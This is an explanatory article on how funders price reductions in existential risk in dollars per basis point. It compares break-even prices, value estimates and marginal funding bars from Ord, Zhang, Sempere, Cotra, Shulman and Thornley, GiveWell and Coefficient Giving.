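# Cost-effectiveness benchmarks for funding existential-risk work, and the ratio of total funding to total risk

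## Existential risk, who pays to reduce it, and how reductions are measured

Existential risk is the probability of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Commonly cited causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. A small number of philanthropic funders pay for research, policy work and training that might make such a catastrophe less likely, and they must choose among proposals whose results nobody will observe directly. To help them choose, some state a price in dollars for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk that a project removes. Published prices for that same reduction range from a few million dollars to tens of billions. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the world, and some arises because people use the same words for different quantities.

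### What counts as existential

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which counts a risk as existential if it threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of what that life could become. Bostrom divides these risks into four classes, one of which is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

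Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the most widely quoted risk estimates, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord leaves the threshold vague on purpose, as Convergence Analysis points out in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. Most of the potential has to be gone, with very little left. On this definition, a world that permanently gave up further technological progress could qualify even if nobody died. Philosophers have not settled the details, such as whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Greaves (2023) surveys the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A funder who counts only extinction will find less risk, and smaller reductions, than one who also counts a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

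A global catastrophe can be much less severe than an existential one. The term loosely covers anything that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Covid-19 did such damage, but Ord said in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* that it "was not an existential risk".

Bostrom puts existential catastrophes in a separate category from a catastrophe that killed most people alive, even though the latter would already be worse than anything in recorded history. His reasoning relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the larger difference between the first two, but Parfit saw it between the last two, because only the third outcome also removes all the history that would have followed. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth at any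 time, for another billion years, would come to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives. A reader who gives little weight to people not yet born has much less reason to treat existential risk as a separate category, though extinction would still kill everyone now alive.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It runs one fund for work on advanced AI and another for biosecurity and pandemics. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a third fund, which supports research, training and career changes outside those two areas and has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. The fund's stated concern is global catastrophic risk, which is a wider category than existential risk, so the whole sum should not be counted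 as spending on existential risk in the strict sense.

The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller. It pools donations from many people and makes mostly modest grants to individuals and young organisations. It is one of several funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants to non-profit groups, largely with money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

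### Why no experiment can measure a reduction

Nobody can measure a reduction in existential risk by comparing treated and untreated groups, the way a charity can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that did not. There is only one world, the catastrophe has not happened in it, and no one would survive an extinction to study it.

A thought experiment shows how impractical it would be to measure a grant's effect on existential risk. Suppose a grant lowers the risk this century from 10% to 9.99%, which would save, on average, one of every 10,000 copies of the world. Detecting that difference by the ordinary standards of a clinical trial (5% significance, 80% power) would require roughly 140 million copies of the world with the grant and as many without it.

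In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord uses the age of the species to reason about natural extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has lasted for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in 500 million, so the natural risk must be far lower than 1% per century. But there is no comparable record for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, the areas on which Coefficient Giving concentrates.

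Estimates of existential risk rely on judgement. Bostrom treats the probability of an existential catastrophe as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence, and he accepts that no rigorous statistical method can fix it precisely for the more speculative technologies. The risk that a grant removes is then the difference between two such degrees of belief, one with the grant and one without it. Bostrom also warns that when the probability given in an analysis is extremely low, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw can easily be larger than the probability itself. The same must hold for an analysis in which a small grant is estimated to remove a millionth of the risk.

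### Basis points and microdooms

Reductions in existential risk are commonly measured in basis points or microdooms. A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage points, or one ten-thousandth. Here it means an absolute reduction of that size in existential risk over the next century, unless stated otherwise. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point.

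With 8 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 expected present lives (8 billion × 0.0001) and one microdoom to 8,000. These are expected values, so a one-basis-point reduction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The conversion applies only to extinction, since some existential catastrophes would leave everyone alive, and it leaves out future people. Bostrom's example of a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or a hundredth of a microdoom, shows how much that omission matters. This reduction is worth 80 expected present lives, or 100 million expected lives if one counts the 10<sup>16</sup> that might be lived on Earth.

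Both units measure absolute reductions, which are easy to confuse with relative ones. A project that takes 1% off a 10% risk lowers it to 9.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. Someone who reads "1%" as one percentage point will credit the project with 100 basis points, ten times too many. The error is larger for smaller risks, as Ord's estimates for different causes show. Aird (2020) collected these estimates in a database of existential-risk estimates, and the conversions to basis points are calculated from them.

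| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, to 2120 | Whole risk, in basis points | A 1% relative cut, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 330 | about 3.3 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

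On these figures, eliminating the risk from asteroids and comets would remove one microdoom, while reducing the risk from AI by 1% would remove a thousand.

### This century and all the centuries after it

A project that reduces existential risk only this century reduces the total risk, the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, by a smaller amount. This is because humanity could avoid a catastrophe this century and still suffer one later. Suppose the risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then falls to zero. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. If a project cuts the first century's risk by one basis point, from 10% to 9.99%, and changes nothing afterwards, the total risk falls to 27.0919%, a reduction of 0.81 basis points.

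In general, a project's effect on total risk equals its reduction in this century's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all later risks. Two people can therefore agree about a project and about this century's risk but disagree about the effect on total risk. If one thinks the danger ends in 2120, a project that removes one basis point of risk this century also removes one basis point from the total. If the other expects twenty more centuries at 10% risk each, the chance of surviving those is about 12%, so the same project removes 0.12 of a basis point from the total. Someone who expects the danger to continue forever must put total risk at 100% with or without the project. On that view, the project adds expected time before the catastrophe but doesn't change the final outcome.

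Ord's view lies towards the optimistic end. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a risk as high as one in six a century cannot last for many centuries, because either it ends in catastrophe or humanity gets it under control. A risk of 1% a century could continue for much longer. Ten centuries at one in six leave a 16% chance of survival, while ten centuries at 1% leave 90%. These figures support his claim but don't show which of the two endings is more likely. Ord's own guess, which Aird also lists, is that humanity has a chance of about one in two of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. Together with his estimate of one in six for the coming century, this implies a 60% chance of a good outcome if humanity reaches 2120 without an existential catastrophe. On his estimates, removing a basis point of risk now therefore adds about 0.6 of a basis point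 to the overall chance of success.

### How large the total risk is

Ord's one in six is the best-known estimate of total existential risk. It dates from 2020, covers the period to 2120 and equals about 1,700 basis points. It assumes that people will recognise the danger and take significant steps against it. Ord thought the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. He warned that each estimate in his table could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even that too confident and suggests that uncertainty about orders of magnitude may still be appropriate. In his 2024 talk, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. None of the four had changed much, and he gave no new total.

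A more recent figure comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention future efforts to reduce the risk. A literal answer would account for them, since it forecasts what will actually happen, but it is unclear whether every respondent reasoned that way. The organisers note that people who work on existential risk have mostly decided beforehand that it is serious. The question also covers outcomes that may not be existential catastrophes. Several respondents remarked that humans could lose control of the future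 without the future losing its value, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

At the low end, Aird lists an estimate of 1% (100 basis points) for the twenty-first century, which the philosopher William MacAskill gave in an interview around the turn of 2020. It is also unconditional, so it should include humanity's response. The summit's estimate of 2,500 basis points is 25 times as high, and the choice between the two changes any calculation that divides money by risk.

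Forecasters less central to the field seem to be less alarmed than the summit's attendees. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely it was that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100, assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030. This is not an estimate of existential risk, since humanity could recover from such a loss, but it is still lower than the summit's median for existential catastrophe. The institute's question excludes disempowerment without mass death, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of respondents probably explains much of the rest.

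### Average and marginal price

The price per basis point is the dollars spent to remove one basis point of risk, so a lower price means a more cost-effective project. A price of $100 million per basis point equals $1 million per microdoom.

The price per basis point of risk removed can be an average over everything bought so far or the marginal price of the next purchase. Suppose funders have removed three basis points, the first for $10 million, the second for $40 million and the third for $250 million. They have spent $300 million, an average of $100 million per basis point. The best unfunded project would remove one more basis point at a marginal price of $400 million. A donor with $100 million who relies on the average will expect to remove a whole basis point, but will remove only a quarter of one if the project can use partial funding at the same rate.

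Marginal prices tend to rise because funders take the best opportunities first. They can also fall for a while, especially in a young field, where an early grant may train the people who make the next project possible.

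## What a price for reducing existential risk can mean

A figure in dollars per basis point can mean the estimated cost of the next basis point of risk reduction, the value of that reduction, or the most it could cost before the money would do more good in a health charity. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) distinguishes these uses and suspects that confusing them has led people to overvalue existential-risk projects. SoGive, a charity-research organisation, commissioned the piece, which Sempere wrote some years before publishing it.

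### Value, break-even price and marginal price

The value of a basis point is the number of lives it saves on average, multiplied by what each life is worth. A basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 people now alive. Sempere suggests valuing a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more, and says he would not know how to choose between $100,000 and one more year. If the 800,000 people would each live another 40 years, a basis point is worth at least $1.6 trillion, at $50,000 a year. According to *the price is right*, the US Department of Transportation will pay $11.8 million to save a life, and at that rate a basis point would be worth about $9.4 trillion.

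The break-even price depends on the cheapest way to save a life, which costs far less than a life is worth. Good health charities save a life for about $5,000, so $4 billion would save 800,000 people if they could spend it all at that rate. A donor who counts only people now alive should therefore prefer an existential-risk project to a health charity if the project costs less than $4 billion per basis point.

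To estimate the marginal price of a basis point of risk reduction, a funder divides the cost of the best projects that still need money by the risk they would remove. The calculation does not use the value of a life.

Sempere explains the difference using headphones as an example. He once estimated that good headphones gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value through better mental health and higher productivity. He would pay $6,000 for them if he had no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish even if his estimate is right. Similarly, someone can believe that a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk is worth trillions of dollars and still refuse to pay $1 billion for it, because another project would achieve the same reduction for $100 million.

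### Why only the marginal price ranks existential-risk projects

Suppose a donor has a fixed budget for existential-risk work and values each basis point of risk removed at *v* dollars. Project *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>* dollars and removes *r<sub>i</sub>* basis points. The donor wants to maximize *v* × (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + …) within the budget. Since *v* multiplies every project's contribution equally, the best selection is the same whether *v* is $4 billion or $9 trillion. If projects can accept partial funding, the donor should rank them by price per basis point, *c<sub>i</sub>*/*r<sub>i</sub>*, and fund the cheapest first until the money runs out.

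A donor who compares each project with the break-even price instead can waste most of the budget. Suppose one project removes risk at $50 million per basis point and another at $1 billion. Both are well below the break-even price of $4 billion, so both beat a health charity. But with $1 billion, the donor could remove 20 basis points through the cheaper project, if its price stayed constant, and only one through the more expensive project.

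The value of reducing risk matters again when the budget can change. A donor who hasn't yet decided between global health and existential risk needs to know the break-even price. A government that can raise taxes could in principle keep buying reductions in risk until the next one costs as much as it is worth.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this point in 2021. Linch Zhang, whose question had started the discussion, reasoned that people keep buying a good until its marginal price equals its marginal benefit, so anyone who valued the world at $200 trillion should fund projects at up to $20 billion per basis point. Another commenter replied that people usually pay a small fraction of what transport or healthcare is worth to them, and that the effective altruism movement might have about $50 billion in total. Zhang's rule is correct for a buyer with unlimited money.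 But $50 billion would buy only 2.5 basis points at that price, and a movement with that budget should hope to spend it all at much lower prices.

### Prices taken from health charities

Zhang asked how many dollars the movement should be willing to trade for one basis point of existential risk. Answers ranged from tens of millions of dollars to $100 trillion, largely because respondents understood "willing to trade" in different ways, several of which Sempere lists.

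A respondent called Khorton gave a break-even price of $3.5 billion, which is 7 billion people multiplied by $5,000 a life and then by 0.0001. Khorton thought this was worth paying even for someone who cares little about future people. The figure is lower than the $4 billion above only because it uses a smaller population.

Zhang mentioned reasons to adjust the figure in both directions. Killing 8 billion people may be much more than twice as bad as killing 4 billion, which would raise the price. But some existential-risk work does little for people now alive, which would lower it. Plans to help civilisation recover after a collapse come too late for most of those who die in it, and projects that take more than 20 years to have an effect come too late for many people alive today. Zhang added that the movement had far less money than Khorton's figure implied. That doesn't affect the break-even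 price, but it means the movement could not remove much risk at that price. Spending $50 billion would remove about 14 of the roughly 1,700 basis points in Ord's estimate.

The comparison also depends on how long the people saved by a health charity would live. A commenter on SoGive's work recalled that GiveWell, which evaluates such charities, treats a saved life as about 40 extra years. If extinction were five years away, a child saved today would gain five years, so the charity would do an eighth as much good for the same money. Someone who expects extinction that soon should accept a much higher price for preventing it.

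Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives a stricter break-even of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or about $670 million per basis point. At 800,000 present lives per basis point, that is about $830 a life. Comparing those lives alone with a charity that saves one for $5,000 would give a break-even of a quarter of a basis point per billion, so Rethink Priorities must be valuing a basis point less, or the alternative more, than Khorton did.

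According to Sempere, the default settings in the organisation's model for comparing causes describe a project that reduces existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, with some chance of making matters worse. If this means 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, the project costs $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The settings are meant to illustrate how a comparison with global health works, so a funder should not treat them as a benchmark or as evidence that anyone has found such a project.

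### Counting the people who come later

Sempere's own answer in 2021 was upwards of $70 billion per basis point, because it included future people. He assumed a constant population of *N* and put a value of *X* dollars on each person in each year. He then discounted the future at a rate *d*, so that each year counts for (1 − *d*) times as much as the year before. Added up over all future years, the value of the future is *N* × *X*/*d*, and a basis point is worth one ten-thousandth of that:

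value of one basis point = 0.0001 × *N* × *X*/*d*

With 7 billion people, $5,000 and a discount rate of 5% a year, the result is $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 and 3%, it is $333 billion. The discount can stand for caring less about later generations, or for a yearly chance of extinction that nobody can prevent. Sempere also tried a rate of 0.01%, to represent a global planner who hardly discounts the future, and got $100 trillion.

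Sempere has since grouped this answer with Khorton's, as based on the price of saving lives today. It fits better as a statement of value, because a health charity saves a whole life for about $5,000, whereas the formula counts $5,000 for each person each year.

Other users objected that assuming a constant population was unrealistic and that small changes in the discount rate greatly changed the result. The discussion ended close to the view that figures like these are upper limits that seldom matter in practice, because a funder can probably buy the same reduction for much less, and that the useful thing to estimate is the price of the cheaper projects.

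### What governments should pay for their own citizens

Knowing what a reduction in risk is worth is more useful to a government than to a donor with a fixed sum, since governments often compare the cost of a safety measure with its benefit to citizens. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that by this test governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter.

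Shulman and Thornley start with the risk to each citizen. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The nuclear war figure is far above Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe because humanity would probably recover from such a war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. With fewer than 9 billion people alive until 2035, a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. After a small allowance for people who will die of something else first, each US citizen's risk of dying in a catastrophe during the next decade is therefore about 1%, which they put at about ten times the risk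 of dying in a car accident.

Under their assumptions, lowering the risk of global catastrophe this decade by one basis point would save about 19,000 Americans on average (340 million × 0.0001 × 5/9). At the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million a life, that is worth roughly $220 billion. This figure can't be compared directly with a price for existential risk, because many global catastrophes would not be permanent. It also leaves out everyone outside the United States.

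The AI estimate accounts for more than half of the 17%, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative. Their argument doesn't depend entirely on AI, because without it the risk of catastrophe over the century is still about 8%, and a citizen's risk over the next decade is about 0.45%, more than four times the risk from car accidents. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke cooled the climate. Some scientists doubt that the cooling would be so severe. Shulman expects a smaller effect, though he and Thornley still put the average death toll in the billions.

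Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out partly for political reasons. If governments gave overwhelming weight to people who may never exist, they would have to impose extreme costs on voters for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley claim that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as policies that gave future people this weight. One exception is refuges designed to help civilisation recover, which do little for most people now alive. They think governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

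A government that accepts this argument still has to find the cheapest ways to reduce the risk. A benefit of $220 billion justifies a large programme, but it is no reason to pay $100 billion for something another agency could do for $1 billion.

### Estimates of the marginal price

Zhang's own answer, written in November 2021, was a funding bar, the highest price a funder will accept, because it addressed what the movement should pay for additional work. Zhang was comfortable with $100 million per basis point if the estimate of the reduction was resilient, meaning unlikely to change much under further scrutiny. For urgent grants, Zhang leaned towards accepting $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding a project now but supported research and seed money, partly because more funds might arrive later. Zhang opposed funding anything that cost far more than $10 billion per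 basis point.

Zhang wanted such a figure to help decide what to research. Ord estimates that this century's existential risk is 0.01 basis points from asteroids and comets and 10 basis points from climate change. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating the first risk would be worth $1 million and eliminating the second would be worth $1 billion, so there is little point in studying asteroid projects that would cost much more than $1 million.

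Zhang based these figures on a project that people had gone from rejecting to accepting over the previous few years, without much new evidence about the project itself. This suggested that its price was near the borderline. Zhang then raised the price twice, first in case he had overestimated how much risk the project removed, and then because he expected the movement to have more money than other funders were assuming. Zhang didn't name the project, so nobody else can check the starting point.

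In principle, the same rate applies to small grants. Zhang gave the example of a $100,000 project that removes a tenth of the asteroid risk, or 0.001 basis points, which again comes to $100 million per basis point. Zhang would have called this a good deal only if somebody outside the movement could run it with little supervision and almost no chance of harm. For a grant that small, the time staff spend finding and evaluating it is a large part of the cost, and estimates of such tiny reductions are rarely reliable.

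In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the range of $100 million to $1 billion was off the cuff and "very not robust". Zhang now thought there were more reasons to raise the range than to lower it, but also considered overspending on marginal projects a worse mistake than underspending, which favoured a cautious bar. Zhang also worried that people would rely on the numbers and cite one another until a guess looked like a consensus. Sempere mentions that Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's estimate to value a wide variety of other projects.

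Another respondent guessed about $1 billion. They thought the movement was already funding far cheaper projects, but saw little hope of expanding them greatly without losing their cost-effectiveness. Someone could therefore accept $1 billion as the price of the next large purchase and still believe that the average price so far was much lower.

Another answer, $34 million to $340 million per basis point, is an estimate of what the Long-Term Future Fund pays. It is not a break-even price, although it uses the cost of saving a child's life. The respondent started with the belief of Ben Todd, of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the fund's grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as those of a global health fund. The respondent then assumed that the health fund saved a life for $4,250 and that the Long-Term Future Fund did good only by preventing the deaths of 8 billion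 people. The price of a basis point is then $4,250 × 800,000 lives, divided by 100 or by 10.

The respondent called this method wrong because it began with the conclusion. No grant was examined, so the result can't be used to test whether Todd was right. The result is also too low if Todd's multiple included the value of future generations. In that case, part of the fund's advantage came from giving more weight to each life saved, and the fund was removing less risk per dollar than the calculation implies.

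#### The reversal test

One respondent started with $50 million for well-directed spending on AI research, policy and field-building, then doubled it to $100 million to allow for money that funders direct less well. The respondent reached the $50 million by asking what sum could comfortably buy a basis point. Answers to that question tend to include a safety margin, because a buyer who wants to be confident of success will name more than the expected price.

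The respondent then reversed the trade, asking whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million away from existing existential-risk organisations in exchange for one basis point less risk. The respondent's answer was clearly no. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its whole history, and the respondent believed that $100 million, granted reasonably well, would remove more than one basis point. Yet if $100 million were the true price of a basis point, the trade would leave the world no worse off.

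The respondent halved both figures to find a sum that would feel like a poor trade in either direction, arriving at $25 million for well-directed money and $50 million for existential-risk funding as it really is. The test can reveal an inconsistency between the two intuitions but not which one is wrong. People may just dislike taking money from organisations that already have it. Zhang reported feeling much better about taking money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from working organisations, although a dollar is worth the same in either place if the reserves will eventually fund similar work.

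### Cotra's $200 trillion

The highest published price that people have treated as a funding bar is roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave this estimate in January 2021 in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Dividing it by 8 billion people gives $25,000 per present life.

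Zhang was puzzled because $20 billion was far above both Zhang's own estimates and what Open Philanthropy's grants seemed to imply. The difference arises because Cotra was trying to find out how much good Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do. That dollar should do the least good, so the funder should support everything that would do more good per dollar and save the rest of its money.

Global health already had a simple minimum for the value of the last dollar. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, could take almost any amount Open Philanthropy had without becoming much less effective per dollar. Cotra looked for an equivalent in existential-risk work, a single programme that could absorb billions of dollars at a steady rate of return. AI research was too small a field, and much of it was relatively cheap. Biotechnology is expensive and employs many people, so Cotra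 chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, rapid detection and stockpiles.

For this estimate, Cotra assumed that civilisation will eventually be able to detect and stop new diseases quickly, and that the programme would bring this ability forward by months or a year. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the world would avoid some fraction of one year's existential risk from pandemics. As an illustration, Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 330 basis points over a century, or 3.3 a year if spread evenly. A programme that avoided half of one year's risk would remove 1.65 basis points and, at $20 billion per basis point, would cost $33 billion.

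Cotra meant the result to be conservative. Open Philanthropy would probably divide its money among several areas, and Cotra thought at the time that work on AI was more cost-effective. The estimate was meant to check that existential-risk work could make reasonable use of all the organisation's money. It did not necessarily change near-term spending, because Open Philanthropy was struggling to find enough suitable people and projects to fund. A funder in that position has no reason to accept $20 billion per basis point for an ordinary grant.

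Cotra's figure is therefore a marginal price, but for a level of spending far above that of 2021. Sempere reads it as a threshold for beating global development work. If only present people count, this holds for cash transfers but not for the best health charities. At $25,000 a life, Cotra's programme is about five times as expensive as a good health charity. It is slightly better than GiveDirectly, because the calculation based on Todd's belief used $4,250 a life for a charity eight times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which implies about $34,000 for the same benefit through cash transfers. To prefer Cotra's programme to the best health charities, a donor has to give some weight to future people.

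### Collections of estimates

Vasco Grilo has collected funding bars from several people. The median is a reduction in existential risk of 2.17 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per dollar, or about $460 million per basis point. Spencer Ericson made a similar, overlapping collection for SoGive and tentatively suggested the median of the respondents' estimates as a threshold. A reader asked why SoGive didn't use the same price per life as in its global health work. Ericson answered that a donor comparing causes should use the same price per life for all of them, while a donor who has already set money aside for existential risk can use a separate threshold. This is the distinction between a break-even price and a funding bar.

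Khorton's $3.5 billion and Zhang's $100 million could both be correct because they answer different questions. Taking a median limits the effect of a few extreme answers but doesn't make such answers comparable. The estimates also aren't independent, because the respondents belong to one small community and could read one another's answers. A friend of Zhang's divided all the movement's money by the remaining risk, and a respondent imagined the movement losing part of its money. Both came close to Zhang's range. Sempere later proposed a bar based on technical AI safety research. At the low end, a reader of SoGive's collection thought that efforts to slow down AI could easily remove a basis point of risk for $1 million.

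The table sorts the main figures by the question each one answers. The dates for Rethink Priorities and Grilo are the latest possible.

| Figure from | Price per basis point | Date | Question answered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | $70 billion or more | 2021 | What is the reduction worth? | Value of a constant population, discounted over future years |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | 2021 | At what price does it beat health charities? | 7 billion lives at $5,000 each |
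| Rethink Priorities | about $670 million | by 2026 | At what price does it beat other causes? | Break-even of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars |
| Cotra | $20 billion | 2021 | What would the next basis point cost after very large spending? | Conservative estimate for one biosecurity programme |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | 2021 | What should a funder pay for the next basis point? | Judgement based on one borderline project |
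| Respondent with a gut estimate | about $1 billion | 2021 | What should a funder pay for the next basis point? | Guess that cheaper projects cannot expand much |
| Respondent who worked backwards | $34 million to $340 million | 2021 | What does the Long-Term Future Fund pay? | Todd's belief that it is 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a health fund |
| Respondent who used the reversal test | $25 million if well directed, $50 million in practice | 2021 | What does the next basis point cost? | Sum that would be a poor trade in either direction |
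| Grilo | about $460 million | by 2026 | What do people say a funder should pay? | Median of collected funding bars |

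## How funders set a bar and compare projects with it

A funder with a fixed budget can pay for the cheapest reductions in risk first. Its funding bar is then the cost per unit of risk reduction of the last project it can afford. Five invented projects show how this works.

| Project | Cost | Basis points removed | Price per basis point | Running total of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
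| B | $40 million | 2 | $20 million | $50 million |
| C | $50 million | 1 | $50 million | $100 million |
| D | $80 million | 1 | $80 million | $180 million |
| E | $100 million | 0.5 | $200 million | $280 million |

A funder with $100 million pays for A, B and C, which together remove 4 basis points, and its bar is $50 million per basis point. With $180 million, it can also pay for D, which removes only one more basis point for the extra $80 million, so its bar loosens to $80 million per basis point.

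Better proposals, by contrast, tighten the bar. Suppose a sixth project would remove 2 basis points for $50 million, or $25 million per basis point. The funder with $100 million would now choose it over C, remove 5 basis points instead of 4, and tighten its bar to $25 million. Two funders who agree about every project can therefore have different bars if their budgets or proposals differ.

Proposals usually arrive over many months, and a funder has to answer the early ones before it has seen the rest, so it must forecast the cost per basis point at which its money will run out. If the funder with $100 million guesses $200 million per basis point and project E applies first, it spends its whole budget on E and removes half a basis point of risk. If it guesses $15 million per basis point, it funds only A and ends the year with $90 million unspent.

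### GiveWell's multiples of a benchmark

GiveWell, which evaluates health charities, publishes the clearest example of such a bar. It estimates how much good a programme does per dollar, and states both this estimate and its bar as multiples of a fixed benchmark. A programme at 8 times the benchmark does eight times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. A lower multiple makes the bar laxer, unlike a bar set as a price, which becomes stricter as the price falls.

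GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness threshold so that it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it. Early in 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026), which made it willing to pay a third more for the same benefit (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33). It lowered the threshold because more money was available. It had committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving had raised its own near-term commitment to $1 billion. GiveWell estimated that the lower threshold might add around $90 million in grants that year. Most of the programmes it funds still score well above 6 times the benchmark, so the threshold understates what its average dollar achieves.

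Open Philanthropy, by contrast, raised its bar when better opportunities appeared. In 2015 it compared grants with cash transfers of the kind GiveDirectly makes. It assumed that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to anyone, which meant that a dollar does about 100 times as much for someone who receives these transfers as for an average American. A grant that raised American incomes therefore had to raise them by at least $100 for each dollar spent. By the end of 2018, GiveWell had found charities that it thought were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and could use another $290 million. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* concluded that the relevant bar was closer to 1,000 than to 100. Staff had made rough estimates for 33 of the organisation's larger grants in American policy and scientific research. All 33 reached 100, but only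 eight reached 1,000.

### Coefficient Giving's single bar

The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since raised the figure to about 2,000. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit, a "Coefficient Giving dollar", as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 of these units. A grant meets the bar if it produces at least 2,000 units per dollar spent, equivalent to a year of healthy life for every $50.

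The calculation uses expected values, so a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return counts the same as a near-certain 3,000-fold return. One example is a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner helps only if regulatory bodies confirm that it is accurate, national regulators use it where lead paint is a serious problem, and manufacturers then put less lead in their paint. Multiplying best guesses for these steps gives an expected 0.16% reduction in the world's lead burden, or about 23,000 healthy years. At 100,000 units per healthy year, that is 2.3 billion units, or roughly 6,500 per dollar.

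A common unit also lets the organisation compare causes. Suppose the weakest grant in one fund buys a healthy year for $60, while the best unfunded proposal in another would buy one for $40. Moving $1 million to the second fund loses about 16,700 healthy years and gains 25,000. As more money moves, the first fund drops its weakest grants and the second has to accept weaker proposals, so the gap narrows. Moving money stops helping once the last dollar in each fund buys the same amount of healthy life.

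The same reasoning applies to money spent in different years, as in Cotra's estimate of what Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do. A funder that is saving for a strong opportunity ten years from now should reject a weaker one today, even if it could spend the money now.

The published bar of 2,000 is best understood as a bar for global health and wellbeing, and it is less clear how far it extends beyond that. Coefficient Giving says that its account is mostly about global health and wellbeing and that "similar principles" guide the rest of its work. It also divides its money among approaches based on different moral views, and it gives no rate for converting basis points into its units. Such a rate would depend heavily on how much future people count. Open Philanthropy had already stopped applying the earlier bar of 100 to all its giving because of considerations about animals and future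 generations.

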